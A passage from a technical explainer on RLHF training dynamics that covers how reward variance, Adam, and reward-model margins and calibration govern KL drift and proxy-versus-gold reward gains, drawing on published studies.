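Because best-of-N ignores the scale of the rewards, it drifts as far for a negligible improvement as for a large one. If four answers differ in score by a thousandth of a point, best-of-4 still moves the full 0.59 nats, while the KL penalty would barely let the policy move. The same problem arises across prompts. With equal numbers of the two kinds of Gaussian prompt from before, whose standard deviations are 0.5 and 2, best-of-16 drifts about 1.83 nats on each and gains 2.2 on average. A tilted policy with the same average drift and one shared β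 would drift 0.2 nats on the first kind and 3.5 on the second, for an average gain of 2.8. Best-of-N would then be about a fifth below the frontier. It came much closer in the experiments, which suggests that reward spread varied far less between prompts in those two datasets.

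## How reward variance sets the speed of movement

Many runs stop long before they reach the tilted optimum. Developers train for a fixed number of steps, or until the scores look good enough, so the finished model's drift depends on how fast the policy was moving as well as where it was heading. Reward variance affects that speed by changing the size of the gradient.

### Why similar scores leave almost no gradient

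For one prompt, with the mean reward $V$ as the baseline, the expected gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta V = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)\big], \qquad A(y) = r(y) - V.$$

If all the answers the policy is likely to give score the same, whether high or low, every advantage is close to zero, and so is the gradient. Even a far better answer has a weight of only one millionth in the average if the policy gives it once in a million samples.

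In the four-answer example, suppose each answer has its own *logit*, the number that the softmax function turns into a probability. The gradient for an answer's logit is $\pi(y)A(y)$. Under the wide reward, the four gradients are −0.375, −0.125, 0.125 and 0.375. Under the narrow reward, each is a tenth as large.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound for real language models with rewards between −1 and 1:

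$$\|\nabla_\theta V\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{SD}(r)^{2/3}.$$

Here $L$ is the answer's length in tokens, SD(r) is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's own answers, and γ measures how strongly the logits respond to small changes in the weights. The mean reward doesn't appear, so the gradient vanishes as SD(r) approaches zero, even when the policy is doing badly.

The bound with exponent 2/3 can be tightened to one proportional to SD(r). Each token adds at most $\sqrt{2}\gamma$ to the norm of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$, so the norm of the gradient is at most $\sqrt{2}L\gamma$ times the mean absolute advantage, which cannot exceed SD(r). The tighter bound is consistent with the example, where rewards a tenth as large gave a gradient exactly a tenth as large.

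PPO's gradient can also be small when reward variance is low. Razin and colleagues show that it differs from the plain policy gradient by an amount that depends on how far the policy has moved since the round began, so the two are equal at the start of each round.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on worked examples, behaves differently. If only one answer is correct and the policy gives it with probability $p$, a 0/1 reward makes RL climb $p$, while supervised training climbs $\ln p$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \ln p$, the RL gradient is smaller by a factor of $p$. In the simplest possible model, with two answers, one logit each and a learning rate of 0.1, the approximate number of steps needed to bring the correct answer up to 50% is:

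| Starting probability | Supervised training | RL with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 66 |
| 1% | 28 | 540 |
| 0.1% | 40 | 5,100 |

Razin and colleagues prove the same pattern for linear models with a small learning rate. Training time grows at least as fast as 1/Var(r) in RL, but only with the logarithm of 1/SD(r) in supervised training. Sampling slows RL further, because if the correct answer starts at a probability of 0.1%, only about 6% of groups of 64 samples would contain it.

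### Vanishing gradients in practice

To see how common the problem is, Razin and colleagues ran PPO on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, with the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had many prompts on which the starting model's answers all scored about equally badly. On two of these, NarrativeQA and ToTTo, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the change in its mean reward was 0.48 and 0.46 for RL, but only 0.05 and 0.16 for supervised training. Inspecting the outputs suggested that the uniformly low scores arose because the model often continued the input text instead of doing the task.

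Poor exploration could explain these results too, since a model that never samples a good answer can't learn from it. So Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. They first taught a network to spread its probability over several randomly chosen labels for each input. Then they rewarded a single label, which for some inputs was one the network had not learned to give. Even with exact gradients, RL failed to reach a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training reached one quickly.

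On NarrativeQA, the default RL run reached a training reward of 0.101, and the usual fixes did not improve it. Raising the learning rate by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 lowered the reward to between 0.012 and 0.053, and higher sampling temperatures or a bonus for randomness did not help either. A larger learning rate amplifies every prompt's gradient equally, so prompts with little reward variance still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. Supervised training before RL raised the reward to 0.537. With only 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the steps in the supervised phase, RL still reached 96% of that reward.

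The models were small, and none of the rewards came from human feedback. But the experiments give a reason for the supervised phase that usually comes before RL. After that phase, the policy produces some good answers, which the reward can distinguish from the bad ones.

### The KL of one step, and of many

The gradient says how hard each update pushes, but not how much KL the push produces. An idealized update gives a clean answer. It multiplies each answer's probability by an exponential of its advantage:

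$$\pi_{k+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_k(y)\,e^{\eta A(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[e^{\eta A}]},$$

where η is the step size. *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) derives this kind of update from mirror descent, which here means maximizing the expected advantage minus 1/η times the KL from the current policy. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) identifies it with the natural policy gradient, a method that corrects the ordinary gradient for how much each change in the weights alters the policy's probabilities.

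It is the tilting formula again, with the current policy as the reference and η in place of 1/β. Taking the logarithm,

$$\ln \frac{\pi_{k+1}(y)}{\pi_k(y)} = \eta A(y) - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[e^{\eta A}].$$

The advantages average zero under the old policy, so for small η the last term is about η²Var(A)/2. Under the new policy their average is about ηVar(A). Averaging the log-ratio over the new policy therefore gives

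$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1} \,\|\, \pi_k) \approx \eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(A) - \frac{\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(A)}{2} = \frac{\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(A)}{2}.$$

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the variance, so Var(A) is the reward variance. With η = 0.1, the first step moves the policy about 0.006 nats under the wide reward and 0.00006 under the narrow one. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) uses a related bound on the KL with its arguments reversed. That KL is at most η² times the variance, twice the approximate value, if the centered exponent stays between −1/4 and 1/4.

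Now repeat the step $n$ times with the same reward. The exponents add up, the baselines cancel, and

$$\pi_n(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{n\eta\,r(y)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_0) \approx \frac{n^2\eta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(r)}{2}.$$

So drift grows with the square of the number of steps, while the sum of the individual steps' KLs grows only in proportion to $n$. For the wide reward with η = 0.1, the figures in nats are:

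| Steps | Drift from the start | Sum of the steps' KLs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 1.39 | 0.08 |

Drift grows more slowly than quadratically once the reward variance starts to shrink. Going from 5 steps to 10 multiplies the drift by three, whereas quadratic growth would multiply it by four. The drift column also matches the earlier figures for the penalized optimum at β = 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1. In this idealized setting, an unpenalized run passes through exactly the policies that are optimal under a KL penalty, and stopping after $n$ steps gives the same policy as optimizing with β = 1/(nη).

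Multiplying the rewards by $c$ has the same effect as multiplying η by $c$. The policy follows the same path $c$ times as fast, so early in training its drift at any given step is $c^2$ times as large.

Real updates also contain sampling noise, which points in a different direction each time. If the noise is independent from step to step, its contribution to the KL grows with $n$ instead of $n^2$. The KL in a noisy run can therefore grow roughly linearly at first, until the consistent part of the updates contributes more than the noise.

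Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that KL from the initial policy grew approximately quadratically in PPO runs on GPT-3-series models with no KL penalty. They add that PPO limits movement away from the recent policy, which makes KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) offers a matching explanation for the square-root relation between reward and KL, which is that a small change in the policy changes the reward in proportion to its size and the KL in proportion to the square of its size.

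Under the idealized update, low reward variance doesn't always make movement slow. With a 0/1 reward, each step multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{\eta}$, however rare that answer is. Going from 0.1% to 50% takes about 69 steps at η = 0.1, where the ordinary gradient took about 5,100. The ordinary gradient is slower because its value for each logit contains an extra factor of $\pi(y)$, which makes the updates to rare answers small. However, as Razin and colleagues note in their 2025 paper, the natural policy gradient requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the model has parameters, so it is impractical for language models.

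### What Adam cancels

So far, multiplying the rewards by ten has meant moving ten times as fast. In most real runs it doesn't, because of the optimizer. Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014), keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient ($\hat m$) and one of its square ($\hat v$). Each update changes the weight by

$$\alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon},$$

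where α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant, by default 10⁻⁸. Multiplying every gradient by $c$ multiplies $\hat m$ by $c$ and $\hat v$ by $c^2$, so apart from ε the factor cancels. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) contrasts this with plain gradient descent, where the size of an update follows the learning rate times the size of the gradient. With Adam it follows the learning rate alone.

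Under Adam, the wide and narrow rewards should train a policy at nearly the same speed if the objective contains nothing else. Adam in effect lowers η in the formula η²Var(A)/2 whenever the overall scale rises. Gao and colleagues rely on this when they rescale their reward models after training, arguing that the change probably would not have affected their RL runs.

*Unit Scaling* (2023) states that the cancellation holds only if the factor stays the same at every step and ε is zero. A nonzero ε rarely matters, but if a weight's gradient is steady at 10⁻⁹, the default ε shrinks its update to about 9% of normal.

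The first condition fails whenever the reward scale changes during training. With Adam's default settings, $\hat m$ averages the gradient over roughly the last 10 steps, and $\hat v$ averages its square over roughly the last 1,000. If a weight's gradient has been steady for a long time and suddenly becomes ten times as large, $\hat m$ catches up much sooner than $\hat v$. Within about 17 steps, the updates are about five times their normal size. Switching midway through a run to a reward model that scores on a wider scale could cause such a jump.

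Reward scale also matters when the objective contains terms that don't scale in proportion to the reward. Larger rewards weaken an entropy bonus (a term that favors more varied answers) just as they weaken a KL penalty. The loss of a PPO value model is a squared error, so multiplying the rewards by $c$ multiplies this loss by $c^2$, which changes its balance with the policy loss if the two models share weights. Adam rescales only the combined gradient, so it can't restore the original proportions.

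Gradient clipping, a cap on the length of each batch's gradient, is another exception. With a cap of 1, gradients of length 0.2 and 0.5 pass through unchanged. If the rewards are ten times as large, the lengths become 2 and 5, and the cap cuts both to 1, so the second batch no longer counts two and a half times as much as the first.

The most important exception is a difference in scale between prompts. Adam normalizes the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt whose rewards are a tenth as spread out as another's still contributes about a tenth as much, other things being equal. This is why low-variance prompts stayed stuck in the GRUE experiments, which all used Adam. GRPO changes these proportions because it whitens each prompt's rewards separately.

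### Accurate but slow

Razin and colleagues asked in 2025 what this means for choosing a reward model. Their first theorem concerns the time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a chosen amount γ. It holds for the proxy reward, the gold reward or any other bounded reward function:

$$t_\gamma \ge \frac{C}{\big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{1/3}}.$$

The average is over the training prompts. $C$ depends on γ, the KL coefficient, the answer length and how strongly the logits respond to the weights. Reducing the average variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time by a factor of 10.

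Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small as well as the initial gradient. The proof needs both, because a small initial gradient could otherwise grow quickly once training starts. The theorem assumes exact gradients and *gradient flow*, the limit of infinitely small training steps.

The slowdown can be worse than the theorem guarantees. Without a KL penalty, multiplying all the rewards by $c$ makes gradient flow follow the same path $c$ times as fast. Shrinking the rewards enough to cut their variance a thousandfold therefore slows training by a factor of about 32. For *tabular* policies, where every answer has its own logit, Razin and colleagues prove a bound that matches this rate.

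However, high variance does not guarantee fast movement. The earlier reward that gives 100 to one answer in 10,000 has nearly the same variance as the wide reward, but the gradient on that answer's logit is only 0.01, compared with 0.375 for D.

The second theorem shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to train on, while a very inaccurate one can be fast. Suppose the wide reward is the gold reward. One proxy scores A, B, C and D at 0, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, so it ranks every pair correctly but barely separates them. Another scores them at 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 1. It ranks only three of the six pairs correctly, yet it moves the policy toward D hundreds of times faster. With a realistic number of possible answers, such a proxy would get almost every pair wrong. At nearly any level of accuracy, some reward models are fast and others slow, so the theorem doesn't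 imply that accuracy is harmful.

Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem because it uses only the reward model's ranking of outputs. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

According to the third theorem, which reward model is better can depend on the policy. Suppose one model gives a high score only to answer C and another only to answer D, and both answers are good. A policy that often gives C but almost never D will learn quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. The second model is better for a policy that often gives D but almost never C. The proofs of the second and third theorems cover only tabular policies, which, unlike neural networks, share no parameters between prompts.

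### Six reward models and one policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts. The gold reward was ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model. They trained five proxy reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of prompts whose comparisons used the policy's own answers instead of those already in UltraFeedback. The sixth proxy was ArmoRM itself with its scores shrunk a thousandfold on half of the training prompts, so it ranked every pair of answers to the same prompt correctly but had low variance.

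Each model's rewards are divided by their standard deviation over 5,000 sampled answers, ten for each of 500 prompts, to put all the models on one scale. The total variance is then 1, so the reward variance in the table is approximately the share of a model's variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from some prompts scoring higher than others, which gives the policy nothing to learn from.

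| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfectly accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gold (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

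After the first epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.982 with the gain in proxy reward and 0.834 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with both, mainly because the set included a perfectly accurate reward model built to have low reward variance. Training with that model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. The average of variance and accuracy predicted gold reward best, with a correlation of 0.940. In the first couple of epochs, training with one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward directly.

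Longer training removed some of that advantage. With the proxies, the gold reward levelled off sooner than with ArmoRM, and in some cases it fell. Policies trained on more accurate models also reached the same gold reward with less KL drift, and the one trained on the perfectly accurate, low-variance model had drifted significantly less than those trained on less accurate models.

The correlation with proxy reward held up fairly well in further experiments, but the one with gold reward did not:

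| Experiment | Correlation of variance with proxy gain | Correlation of variance with gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 |
| Pythia-1B, other reward normalization | 0.936 | 0.279 |
| Pythia-1B, other gold model | 0.887 | 0.391 |
| Pythia-1B, supervised training on UltraFeedback | 0.662 | 0.259 |

In the last row, five of the six reward models had nearly the same variance, so differences in variance could explain less. The table still suggests that variance is a good predictor of how fast a policy's training reward rises, but a poor predictor of whether its answers improve. Each correlation is based on only six reward models, one of which is an artificial extreme case.

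Tests with four publicly available reward models gave similar results. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy tested. On Pythia-1B, it produced the largest gain in proxy reward, 0.474, but the smallest gain in gold reward, 0.108. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had lower variance and raised proxy reward by only 0.322, but it raised gold reward by 0.176.

The best reward model also changed with the policy, as the third theorem allows. For a supervised version of Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest gain in gold reward (0.320), even though two of the others scored far higher on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the largest gain (0.124). All four reward models produced about half as much reward variance on the instruction-tuned version, presumably because its answers were already more alike in quality.

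In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that multiplying all the rewards by a constant to raise their variance didn't change the trends. They suggest that scaling amplifies the noise in the gradient along with the signal. A simpler explanation is that all these runs used Adam, which normalizes the size of updates, so a constant factor would mostly cancel, apart from weakening the KL penalty. The artificial slow model was slow because its scores were tiny on half the prompts and normal on the rest, which Adam can't correct.

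### Widening the rewards on purpose

*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a less crude way to raise reward variance. The method, GRPOVI, replaces the rewards of the answers GRPO samples for a prompt with new ones that have the largest possible variance. The new rewards must stay within fixed limits, never reverse the order of two answers, and keep the same mean when each answer is weighted by its probability under the reference policy. Finding them adds almost no time to a training step.

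The solution has at most three different values. The best answers get the upper limit, the worst get the lower limit, and any others share one value in between. With limits of 0 and 3 and equal weights, the wide reward's 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0, 3 and 3, and the variance rises from 1.25 to 2.25. No answers swap order, but C and D now tie.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on a Pythia model with two of the public reward models, GRM-Gemma-2-2B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, again using ArmoRM as the gold reward. They sampled eight answers per prompt, made one pass through the training prompts and repeated each run four times. With both reward models, GRPOVI reached a clearly higher gold reward than ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps, on training and test prompts.

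The higher variance may not have caused the improvement, because GRPO whitens the rewards in each group, which removes any increase in spread. In the four-answer example, the original rewards become advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and the adjusted ones become −1, −1, 1 and 1. Both sets have a variance of 1, so the idealized update would move the policy equally far in KL. The adjusted advantages would raise the original reward about 11% more slowly, because for a given variance, the reward rises fastest when the advantages are proportional to it.

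The new shape of the rewards may have helped instead. If the proxy's finer distinctions among good answers are mostly errors, erasing them could improve the gold reward. The weighting could also matter. The probabilities of long answers often differ by many orders of magnitude, so a single answer, often the shortest, can carry nearly all the weight. The method then pushes the rewards of all answers ranked above that one to the upper limit and the rewards of all those ranked below it to the lower limit. Yang and colleagues' experiments don't separate these possibilities.

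They also don't report KL, so it is unknown how far each policy drifted to get its reward. A method can look better at a given step because it gets more gold reward per nat of KL, or because it has moved further along the same path. In the second case, ordinary GRPO would catch up with more steps or a higher learning rate, and the faster run would also start overoptimizing sooner. Only a comparison at equal KL can distinguish these two explanations.

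If nothing rescales the rewards afterwards, widening them can make the policy drift further and gain less, as the four-answer example shows. With β = 1, the optimal policy for the original wide reward drifts 0.44 nats and gains 0.99. The optimal policy for the adjusted reward drifts 0.50 nats but gains only 0.90 by the original scores, because the adjusted reward no longer scores D above C.

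## Where a reward model's scale and margins come from

When a program checks answers against a known solution, the spread of the rewards depends only on how often the policy succeeds. A learned reward model has no natural scale. Its training determines how far apart its scores are, and two models that rank answers equally well can have very different margins.

### A margin is a log-odds

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that people prefer one answer to another are $e^{\text{margin}}$. The tilted optimum multiplies the policy's own odds by $e^{\text{margin}/\beta}$, so the two can be compared directly:

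| Margin | Odds of preference | Share who prefer the better answer | Factor on the policy's odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% | 148 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 22,000 |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 10¹³ |
| 6 | 403 | 99.75% | 10²⁶ |

Raising the margin from 3 to 6 changes the predicted share by less than 5 percentage points, and few datasets are large enough to show the difference. But the policy responds to the margin itself, so a difference that annotators could hardly detect can have a large effect in RL.

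The loss depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change it. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, prove that such per-prompt constants also leave the optimal policy unchanged when an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty. The loss does constrain the scale, because doubling every score changes the predicted probabilities and therefore the loss.

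### Noisy labels hold margins down, and clean ones let them grow

Suppose a share $q$ of annotators prefers A to B, and the dataset contains many of their votes. At a margin of $d$ the average loss is

$$-q\ln\sigma(d) - (1-q)\ln\sigma(-d),$$

which is lowest at $d = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. Disagreement keeps this finite. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, cite an agreement rate of 72.6% between annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. If every pair were equally hard, each annotator would pick the more popular answer about 84% of the time, and the best margin would be about 1.6.

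But many datasets contain only one vote per pair, so the recorded $q$ is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the margin rises. A model flexible enough to rank every training pair correctly can always lower its loss by multiplying all its scores by a constant greater than 1.

This growth is slow under plain gradient descent. If a single pair's margin $d$ starts at zero and can move freely, then in the limit of small steps it satisfies $d + e^d = 1 + t$, where $t$ is training time. The margin reaches 3 at $t = 22$ and 6 at $t = 408$. Accuracy is the same at both times because the ranking is correct from the first step, but the scale has doubled. With a strong KL penalty, doubling the scale roughly quadruples the drift of the optimal policy. Adam can make the margin grow faster because it partly compensates for shrinking gradients.

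Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example in which the margins also grow unevenly. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare the first and second answers a thousand times, but the first and third only once. The first answer's estimated margin over the second is close to 1. Its estimated margin over the third goes to plus infinity if the single vote favored the first answer, which happens 73% of the time, and to minus infinity otherwise. If it goes to minus infinity, the policy moves entirely to the third answer for any finite β.

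Excessive margins can raise the loss on held-out pairs without changing accuracy. If a model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly and gives every pair a margin of the same size, its loss is lowest, at 0.61, when that size is 0.85. At a size of 3, the loss is 0.95, worse than the 0.69 of a model that scores all answers equally.

Developers usually deal with this by stopping early. According to Zhu and colleagues, InstructGPT's developers saw the test loss rise after one epoch, a single pass through the data. Meta trained its reward models for one epoch for the same reason, according to *Llama 2* (2023), and Lambert calls training for one epoch the most common practice. Stopping early limits the scale but doesn't set it to a particular value, since the margins after one epoch also depend on the learning rate and the size of the dataset.

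### Softer labels and magnitude penalties

Label smoothing explicitly limits the margin by replacing the target probability of 1 with $1-m$. However long training lasts, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\ln\frac{1-m}{m}$, which is 2.9 for $m = 0.05$ and 4.6 for $m = 0.01$.

Zhu and colleagues instead soften the labels during training by moving each one toward the model's current prediction after every epoch. A pair with few comparisons gets a soft label before its margin has had time to grow. In the simple case where every answer has its own score, they show that the method learns the true preferences for well-covered pairs and largely ignores rare ones.

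Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, measured how much smoothing shrinks margins by training small reward models on about 100,000 pairs for one epoch. They kept the average softening at about 4% but varied how it was distributed across pairs. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the average margin on new pairs fell by 17% when all pairs from the same source got equal softening, by 10% when each pair's softening was based on a separate estimate of how clear the preference was, and by 18% when those same values were shuffled among the pairs. Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every case.

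If all margins shrank by 17%, drift would fall by about 31% under a strong KL penalty, but raising β by a fifth would have the same effect. To achieve something that raising β can't, a change to reward-model training must shrink some margins, preferably the unjustified ones, more than others.

Lin and colleagues tested for this by scaling down a reward model trained without smoothing until its average margin matched that of a smoothed one. They then edited answers and compared how much the two models' scores changed. With equal softening and APLOT, a loss that adapts its margin to each pair, the edits changed the smoothed model's scores less than scaling alone would predict. The extra reduction was about 3% of the original average margin for edits to length, sentiment and agreement, and about 2% for formatting edits. These effects are small, and Lin and colleagues did not train a policy on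 any of the models.

Another way to limit margins is to penalize their size by adding $\lambda d^2$ to the loss. Even a perfectly separable pair then has a finite best margin, about 2.8 for λ = 0.01 and 4.7 for λ = 0.001. A method called BSR, which Lin and colleagues also tested, penalizes the square of the average reward in a batch. This mainly fixes the constant that the preference loss leaves free. If one answer's score rises by 3 and the other's falls by 3, the margin grows by 6 but the penalty stays the same. According to Lambert, most reward models have no regularization beyond the preference loss itself.

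### Losses that require a margin

Other methods deliberately push margins up. Meta's annotators for Llama 2 recorded how much better the preferred answer was, and the developers put this into the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}} - m\big).$$

They tried two sets of values for $m$ on the helpfulness reward model:

| Annotator's rating | Small $m$ | Large $m$ | Accuracy, no $m$ | Accuracy, small $m$ | Accuracy, large $m$ |
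|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Adding $m$ raised accuracy over all pairs by half a point at most, but it can have a large effect on scale. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer one answer, and the same $m$ applies whichever answer an annotator picks. Without $m$, the best margin is 2.9. With $m = 1$ it is 3.9, and with $m = 3$ it is 5.9. The margin then no longer estimates the log-odds, since under Bradley-Terry a margin of 5.9 would mean that 99.7% of people agree, rather than 95%.

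*Llama 2* reports that the margin term pushed scores toward two extremes, especially when the margins were large, and warns that PPO can be sensitive to this change. The method is now mostly of historical interest. Lambert notes that Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because its benefit diminished with scale.

Qin and colleagues wanted the same benefit without the detailed ratings. For pairs whose margin is below the current batch's average, their loss sets $m$ to that average. It leaves the other pairs unchanged. Under the ordinary loss, the push on a pair has weight $\sigma(-d)$, which shrinks as the margin $d$ grows and is only 0.0025 at a margin of 6. If the code treats the batch average as a constant, a pair below the average gets a weight of at least 0.5, however large the margins have become.

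Their case for larger margins is weak. They had GPT-4 rate the strength of each preference in part of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and training with these ratings as margins raised test accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7%. They also read the clustering of ordinary margins near zero as a lack of confidence, but a well-calibrated model of the same accuracy should produce margins near zero. The models they examined ranked only 59% to 72% of test pairs correctly, which corresponds to typical margins of about 0.4 to 0.9.

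In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested two margin-based losses on two base models and two datasets, and neither loss was consistently better than plain Bradley-Terry.

### How the choice of pairs affects the scale

The margin between two answers also depends on how differently the reward model represents them. A typical reward model turns each answer into a vector $h$ and computes the score as $w \cdot h$ plus a constant. The margin is therefore $w \cdot (h_{\text{winner}} - h_{\text{loser}})$, and it can't exceed the length of $w$ times the distance between the vectors. This distance also scales the gradient for $w$. Among pairs with nearly the same ranking error, Xie and colleagues measured larger gradients where the distance was larger.

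So after one epoch, a refusal and a harmful reply may be far apart in score, while two programs that differ by one fatal bug are close together, even if annotators were equally sure about both pairs. Increasing $w$ enough to separate the programs would widen every other margin too. Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, weights each pair in inverse proportion to its distance. It improved results on the reasoning part of RewardBench by more than 5%.

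The way developers build the pairs can change the scale even when nobody's preferences change. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyzes datasets in which the winner is the best of N samples, and proves that the learned margins grow linearly with N. A simple case shows why. Let the loser be one further independent sample, and take two answers at percentiles $u$ and $u'$ of the reward distribution. The first is the winner and the second the loser with a probability proportional to $u^{N-1}$, and the reverse happens with a probability proportional to $u'^{\,N-1}$. The Bradley-Terry margin is the logarithm of the ratio:

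$$(N-1)\ln\frac{u}{u'}.$$

The reward margin between answers at the 90th and 50th percentiles is 0.6 with N = 2 and 8.8 with N = 16. A developer who switches from the N = 2 dataset to the N = 16 dataset without changing β effectively reduces the KL penalty to a fifteenth of its strength relative to the reward.

### Target margins in SimPO

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. In one of them, SimPO, the policy's own log-probability per token, times a constant $a$, takes the place of the reward. The loss is

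$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{a}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w) - \frac{a}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l) - \gamma\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the winner, $y_l$ the loser, $|y|$ an answer's length in tokens and γ the target margin.

Çağatan and Akgün varied the margin γ while training Pythia-1B to summarize Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which works well for the related method DPO, every run overoptimized, from γ = 0 to γ = 2. Larger margins made it worse, and the probabilities of the training answers became extremely low. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, results were much better, and a suitable margin helped. They ran each setting only once, so small differences between margins could be noise, but the contrast between learning rates is clear.

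These results are weak evidence about margins in an RL reward, which affect the policy differently. In SimPO, γ is a target that the policy itself has to meet. With $a = 2$ and two 50-token summaries, a target of 1 requires the policy to make the winner $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times as probable as the loser. SimPO has no reference policy to limit this change, and the loss keeps pushing, more weakly, after the policy meets the target. In RL with a KL penalty, a margin of 1 between two answers changes their odds by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ at the optimum, and the objective pushes them no further. The $m$ in a reward model's loss affects the policy only through the scores, which an engineer can rescale before RL begins.

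### Information or overconfidence

A large margin is informative if people prefer the higher-scoring answer as often as the margin implies. Among held-out pairs with margins near 3, they should choose it about 95% of the time. If they choose it only 73% of the time, the margins are three times too large.

When two answers are equally likely, their true margin is 1, and β = 1, a calibrated reward model moves the optimal policy 0.11 nats and raises the true reward by 0.23. An overconfident model that assigns a margin of 6 moves the policy 0.68 nats, about six times as far. If that model ranks the answers correctly, the true reward rises by 0.50, about twice the calibrated gain. If it ranks them incorrectly, the true reward falls by 0.50.

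When all margins are too large by the same factor, multiplying them by one constant corrects them. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real conversations with users, fits confidence as $\sigma(a \times \text{margin} + b)$ on half of a benchmark's pairs. On the other half, the predicted confidence differed from the actual accuracy by 2.76% on average. That error is small, but it was measured after fitting, and RL uses the raw scores. An engineer who wants calibrated rewards would have to multiply the scores by $a$ first.

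Rescaling the rewards by a constant cannot fix the three-answer example from Zhu and colleagues, where one margin is correct and the other is infinite. Shrinking both margins would make the well-supported preference too weak long before it brought the other down to a reasonable size. This uneven overconfidence moves the policy furthest on the prompts with the least data.

Small margins can be misleading too. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) considers answers that are either good or bad, with noisy scores. The noise gives answers of equal quality different raw scores. Rounding the scores to two levels at the ideal threshold removes these false distinctions and keeps the real one between good and bad answers. The proof assumes that the ideal threshold for each prompt is known, but finding it is much of the difficulty in practice.

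A reward model can also become miscalibrated as the policy changes. As Meta's chat models improved, annotators rated a growing share of answer pairs as negligibly different or unsure. A calibrated reward model would give such pairs smaller margins, which would reduce the pressure on the policy to drift. A reward model that still scored them 3 points apart would push the policy as hard as before.

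## When drift starts to reduce true quality

The true quality of a policy trained on an imperfect reward model usually improves at first, then levels off or falls. Researchers have studied that turning point most carefully as a function of KL divergence.

### Gold and proxy reward models

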